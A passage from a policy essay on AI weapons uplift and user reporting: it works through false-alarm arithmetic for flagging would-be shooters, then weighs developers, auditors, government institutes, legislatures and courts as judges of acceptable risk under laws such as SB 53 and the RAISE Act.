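| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the automated flag | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| After a typical violence tool instead | 8 | 640 | 1.3% |

The reviewers in this example are very good, yet six out of seven people they escalate are harmless, and the reviewers and the automated system miss a total of two planners. The violence tool hardly helps, because it clears only about a third of the harmless people. The system would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct, which is less than a hundredth of the false-alarm rate in the example.

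People planning a mass shooting are probably much rarer than 10 in a million. If there were only one in a million, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms for 0.9 correct flags on average.

### Missed warnings and needless visits

The Standard reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers claim OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". It is plausible that thousands of accounts would meet a looser threshold for reporting. With 500 million users and the rates in the example, human reviewers would escalate about 29,000 people, 25,000 of them harmless. Whether that is too many depends on what happens to them. A 14% chance of stopping an attack may justify a short conversation with a police officer, but an arrest or an armed raid on a teenager's home would need much stronger evidence.

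OpenAI has argued against frequent referrals. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the law firm that represents the families, reports the company's comment that unannounced police visits could cause a young person "distress". Many users also object to the monitoring. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report conversations. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to a model on their own computer, nobody can flag them, and some lose a chatbot that would have advised them to seek help.

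Privacy is a weaker reason not to report a user once trained staff have found a credible threat. According to Tom's Hardware, British Columbia notes in its complaint that the privacy policy in force for Canadian users in June 2025 already allowed OpenAI to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy didn't require OpenAI to do so, so the company decided whether to report.

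Some responses are less drastic than calling the police. OpenAI can already notify parents who have linked their account to their child's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Such measures do less harm to a user who turns out not to be dangerous, so they make sense even when danger is less likely. They work badly if the contact is a likely victim or if the user never names a contact.

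Governments could also set the threshold. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds". *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues instead for openness about companies' practices. A law that punished companies only for missed attacks would give them a reason to report almost everyone their systems flag. In the example, the police would then get about 1,009 names instead of 58, and would have to investigate 950 more harmless people to find one more planner.

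## Who is competent to judge, and who should?

OpenAI wrote the reporting rule that it applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, and developers also set their own thresholds for uplift, meaning how much a model helps attackers. Whether another institution should make these decisions depends on whether it can estimate uplift and whether it has the right to decide how much is acceptable. Virologists may be better than a legislature at making the estimate, but the legislature has a stronger claim to decide what is acceptable.

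### What the job requires

To estimate a model's uplift, people need to know both the science of a weapon and how attackers work. Few know both, so Amazon used separate technical and operational panels in its planning study. Testers also need the model without its safeguards, since a test of the public version partly measures how well the safeguards hold. They need secure storage because some of their results could help an attacker. They need to know enough statistics to recognise a study too small to detect an effect, and they have to finish before a newer model replaces the one they tested. Readers will also trust the estimate more if the people who made it gain nothing from a particular answer and have to account for their mistakes.

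Few people have done this kind of work. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for their interviews about uplift studies, and in the later rounds interviewees often recommended people who were already on the list. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 12 had subject specialists on the team and eight had social scientists, so perhaps only four had both.

Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, according to the account of the Active Site trial that METR published. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing models. The account proposes two trials a year, which would cost about $3.8 million, less than 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that new American state laws treat as a large developer. But the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year, so running two a year would require at least two such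 teams working continuously.

According to the same account, adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if everyone can choose among the models, as in Active Site's trial, but such a trial can't show which model helped. To compare models, researchers would need a separate group of participants for each. Studies of whether models help experts design new weapons would be harder still, because suitable teams are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to measure their success against.

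The table gives a rough comparison of the institutions that might do the judging.

| Institution | Specialist knowledge | Access to the model without safeguards | Speed | Independence | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some, and can hire more | Full | Days to weeks | Low | Owners, and courts afterwards |
| Contracted experts | High in their own fields | If the client allows it | Weeks to months | Partial | The client |
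| Government institute | High, including secret knowledge | If the developer agrees | Weeks to months | High from industry, low from ministers | Ministers |
| Auditor | Can hire it | As far as the audit needs it | Yearly | Partial, since the developer pays | The developer and the state |
| Legislature | Low, but hears witnesses | None | Years | Exposed to lobbying | Voters |
| Judge and jury | Low, but hear experts | Possible through discovery | Years | High | Appeal courts |

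### Developers and the experts they pay

A developer has the unrestricted model before anyone else. Its engineers know how to get good answers from the model, and the developer has records of how people used earlier versions. The developer can also act on a worrying result the same day. An outsider who could start only when training ended would either delay the release by months or finish testing after the release.

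However, the developer also profits from the release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. These cases show why outsiders want enough detail to check a safety claim, though they aren't evidence that AI developers have done the same.

The STREAM standard is a checklist of what AI developers should report about their tests, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers how many questions a test had, which safeguards were active, how closely human graders agreed, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test thoroughly.

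*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or the conditions that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

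Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 and its older o1 model on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

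Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM and acknowledge that others might grade the reports differently. They asked each company to comment on a draft. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

The lack of stated conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong matters most when deciding whether a developer should judge its own model. If a company states in advance which results would make it add safeguards, outsiders can check whether it kept its word, but if it decides afterwards, it can use almost any set of results to justify a release. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but not how it would combine the tests into a decision, while OpenAI used thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding set of results that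 would indicate higher risk. This seems a modest request, because the company could still depart from it and explain why.

Developers often hire outside specialists to fill gaps in their knowledge. These specialists can check whether an answer about a virus is right, and unlike the developer's staff, they don't depend on the company for their careers. But the developer usually chooses the question and the model, and may decide what to publish. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues defined the criteria for uplift together with weapons specialists from Nemesys Insights, who are co-authors. Their involvement probably improved the criteria, but it also means that somebody else has to judge whether the criteria were strict enough.

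Knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee good predictions about it. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

### What stays secret

Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report of how a model helped people plan an attack would help others plan one.

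The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes three tiers for reporting biological safety tests of AI models in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public tier includes key findings and a study's limitations. Trusted networks would also see the full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. The tier of some items, including the key findings, may depend on the test's results.

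That exception is understandable, but it could make the public record too reassuring. Suppose three out of ten studies find large uplift. If developers publish all seven reassuring studies but only one of the three alarming ones, the public sees large uplift in one study out of eight instead of three out of ten. Readers could correct for this if developers announced every study at the start, even those whose results they later withheld.

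STREAM recommends that developers share any details they withhold from a published report with an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. This lets someone without a stake in the release see the evidence, though the public still can't. The statement is useful only if it makes clear what the third party saw and whether it was free to disagree.

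### Government institutes and nuclear secrets

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models from several developers, sometimes before release. They don't sell models, and they can compare rival systems on the same test. Their staff can also work with classified information, which companies can't obtain without government permission.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where the choice of judge matters. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out, until the government declassifies it. A chemist can check an answer about a chemical against published research, but a physicist without a security clearance often can't tell whether an answer about a bomb is correct. Physicists who do have a clearance can't publicly confirm a correct answer,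 because that would reveal the secret.

A court faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no access to secret documents and said he had used public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He was judging uplift by the time the article might save rather than by whether its facts were public. Warren relied heavily on sworn statements, some of them secret, from government experts, and temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether he was right.

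The state can share its judgement about what is dangerous without revealing classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and its staff didn't need to learn the classified facts behind it. But nobody outside the government can check whether the list is too broad or too narrow.

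Chemical and biological weapons are different because many of the people who understand them work at universities and companies. A government's advantage there comes more from its intelligence about attackers and its secure laboratories.

The two institutes' main weakness is that they depend on developers' cooperation. A developer that dislikes the terms of a test can decline it unless a law or contract requires it. Secrecy also weakens the institutes' evidence. AISI's report on its laboratory studies of novices left out the success rates, so readers have to trust AISI's interpretation.

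Governments have interests too. When the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, it also gave the centre the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. An agency that promotes an industry may hesitate to publish evidence against that industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and moved regulation to a separate agency. A government institute would be more credible if it could publish its findings without a minister's approval.

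### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York don't require such audits.

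Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted report, signed by the lead auditor, that lists any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

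The auditor decides whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, not how much uplift is acceptable. The developer defines its own thresholds, so a company with a lax threshold could pass the audit while one that missed a strict threshold failed. The law also doesn't require the auditor to know anything about viruses or terrorism.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*. Factories there usually hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund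 and had some of their measurements checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

Illinois has banned auditors' fees that depend on the result but hasn't adopted random assignment or central payment. It could adopt both fairly easily, since the law already lets a state agency charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme. But measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a company has managed a catastrophic risk, so checks on auditors of AI companies might catch fewer errors.

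A shortage of auditors may be a more immediate problem. In an earlier version of their bill, California's lawmakers had planned annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois expects there to be enough auditors by 2028. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. A register can help clients find auditors and exclude dishonest ones, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor can judge uplift.

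The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also relies on outsiders. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that follow it agree to use independent evaluators for their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic because few people do this work, but it removes independent evaluation where expertise is scarcest. Developers also define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office.

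In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Embedded evaluators could solve the problems of access and speed, because they could test a model during training rather than in the last few days before release. Their independence depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who needs its permission to publish, is about as independent as a contractor.

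### What legislatures have decided

California, New York and Illinois have used almost the same definition of the danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

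Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended text published by the New York State Senate sets it at more than 50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York and California use the same definition.

This wording sets the size of the harm but not its probability, so developers must decide for themselves whether a 1% chance of an attack, or a 0.01% chance, is a material risk. The size of the harm also doesn't limit what a developer may release. All three laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their own thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) writes that California's law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

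"Expert-level assistance" differs from uplift. Amazon's study found expert-level instruction on chemical weapons but confirmed no material uplift, so legislators could disagree about whether its model met the definition. The requirement that the model materially contribute to the harm brings the definition closer to uplift, but the law sets no threshold for how large a material contribution must be.

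The California and Illinois laws exclude risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are the broad class of AI systems that includes chatbots. The baseline is therefore a world without such models, and a developer can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. As a result, the laws still cover risk that accumulates from one model to the next.

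The exclusion is less clear when a model's summary combines facts that are public only separately. A court could find that no public source had the summary in a substantially similar form. A developer could reply that a good reader would have produced the same summary. The California committee lists the exclusion among the amendments lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents, so it was partly a political compromise.

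None of the three definitions would normally cover a shooting that a person carried out with a chatbot's advice, even if more than 50 people died. The weapon isn't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a human committed the crime.

| Law or code | Status | Who sets the threshold for uplift | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer | State attorney general |
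| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Developer | Paid auditor and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Developer, with reasons | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office |

New York's law gives the state the most room to develop expertise. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can update its rules more quickly than a legislature can amend a law. As a financial regulator, the department is used to inspecting companies, but it will have to hire people who understand weapons.

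Legislatures can claim to speak for the people who would bear the risk, and they can compel a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. But they are slow and susceptible to lobbying. While SB 53 was in progress, lawmakers removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. For the smallest company these duties now cover, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly reports a high tolerance for risk does not violate this rule.

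### Judges and juries

Jurors have no stake in the industry, and they hear experts from both sides challenge each other. They may also see internal records that no auditor or researcher has seen. When they decide whether a company took reasonable care, they already combine technical evidence with their own view of how much risk a company may impose on others.

But a jury judges one harm after it has happened. It can't test a model before release, and two juries may reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster, such as an outbreak, that would cost more than the company is worth, because it couldn't pay the full damages. Courts are better suited to shootings, where the victims are identifiable and a developer could pay the damages.

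### How much uplift is too much?

Suppose everyone agrees that a model would save 30 lives a year by helping medical researchers, but would also raise the annual chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by 0.01 percentage points, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. Someone who counts only expected deaths would release the model. Someone who thinks 100,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number one at a time might give each death from an attack five times the weight, and would withhold it. A third person might object that the victims never agreed to bear a risk for other people's benefit. More research in virology couldn't resolve this disagreement, because all three already accept the same facts.

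The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made this kind of choice in 1986, when it decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden death in an accident. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that goal, but they can't calculate what the goal should be.

Experts can reply that laypeople can't set a level they don't know how to interpret. A member of parliament may not know whether 0.88 points on a ten-point scale is a large improvement, or how to read an odds ratio. They will probably accept whatever number the experts suggest, and then the experts have made the decision without being accountable for it.

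This is a good argument against asking the public to choose a score on a test, but a weaker one against asking them to choose between outcomes. People without scientific training can compare one extra outbreak every thousand years with millions of blocked requests from legitimate researchers, just as jurors can decide whether a safety device was worth its cost.

But the comparison works only if experts can reliably translate test scores into outcomes, and so far they can't. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for a major outbreak differed so widely that, if a legislature set the limit at 0.1% a year, some experts would put the risk well below the limit and others at ten times the limit. The legislature would still have to decide what a developer may do when estimates fall on both sides. That decision trades false alarms against missed dangers, and laypeople can understand it without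 knowing any biology.

Experts' estimates also contain value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Amazon's threshold, an improvement to the plan of at least 10% of the scale, is an example. A researcher more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm would have set it lower. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and let others accept or reject the claim. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability is itself a decision to accept something.

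Jeffrey's advice is useful even if Rudner is right. An expert who reports a range of effects and the assumptions behind it leaves more of the decision to others than one who reports only that a model showed "no material uplift". Publishing results under several possible thresholds would leave even more of the decision to them.

### Ways to divide the work

The American state laws let developers set the level of acceptable risk and have officials or auditors check that developers follow their own rules. This is quick, and each company can revise its tests as models change. But it also lets the companies that profit from the risk decide how much of it everyone else must accept.

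Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition might produce better tests than a government department would design. It could also reward the regulator that asks the least, as the factories' auditors did in Gujarat, so the government would need to check the results and withdraw licences. That is difficult if the outcome is an attack that may not happen for decades. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.)

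Under another division, experts would estimate how much a model helps attackers, a legislature or an appointed commission would set the acceptable level of harm, and courts would handle harm to particular people. Independent teams could run the kind of trials METR's account proposes, paid for by a common fund that all developers contribute to, while government institutes handled the parts that need secret knowledge. The legislature or commission would also decide who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Developers would still decide on each release, because nobody else is fast enough, but they would have to apply the level that the legislature or commission set.

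The public body's slowness is less of a problem in this arrangement, because people's views about how many deaths are acceptable don't change with every model the way estimates of uplift do. A legislature could therefore review the level every few years. It would need to set the level in terms of harm rather than a test score, since a score can become obsolete within months.

The public body and the courts could reach different conclusions about the same company. A developer might stay within the official risk level and still be sued after an attack. In American negligence law, following a regulation usually counts in a company's favour but doesn't protect it completely. One reason to keep this rule is that a commission that accepts ten expected deaths a year has decided that the benefits to society justify the risk, but it hasn't decided that the families of those ten people should bear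 the loss.

This arrangement would fit biological and chemical weapons better than shootings. No trial can estimate how a chatbot affects someone's decision to kill, so the experts would have little evidence to give the public body. For shootings, a public decision about when a company must alert someone about a user would probably be more useful. Police and threat assessors know more about that than virologists do, and British Columbia has already asked for a national standard.
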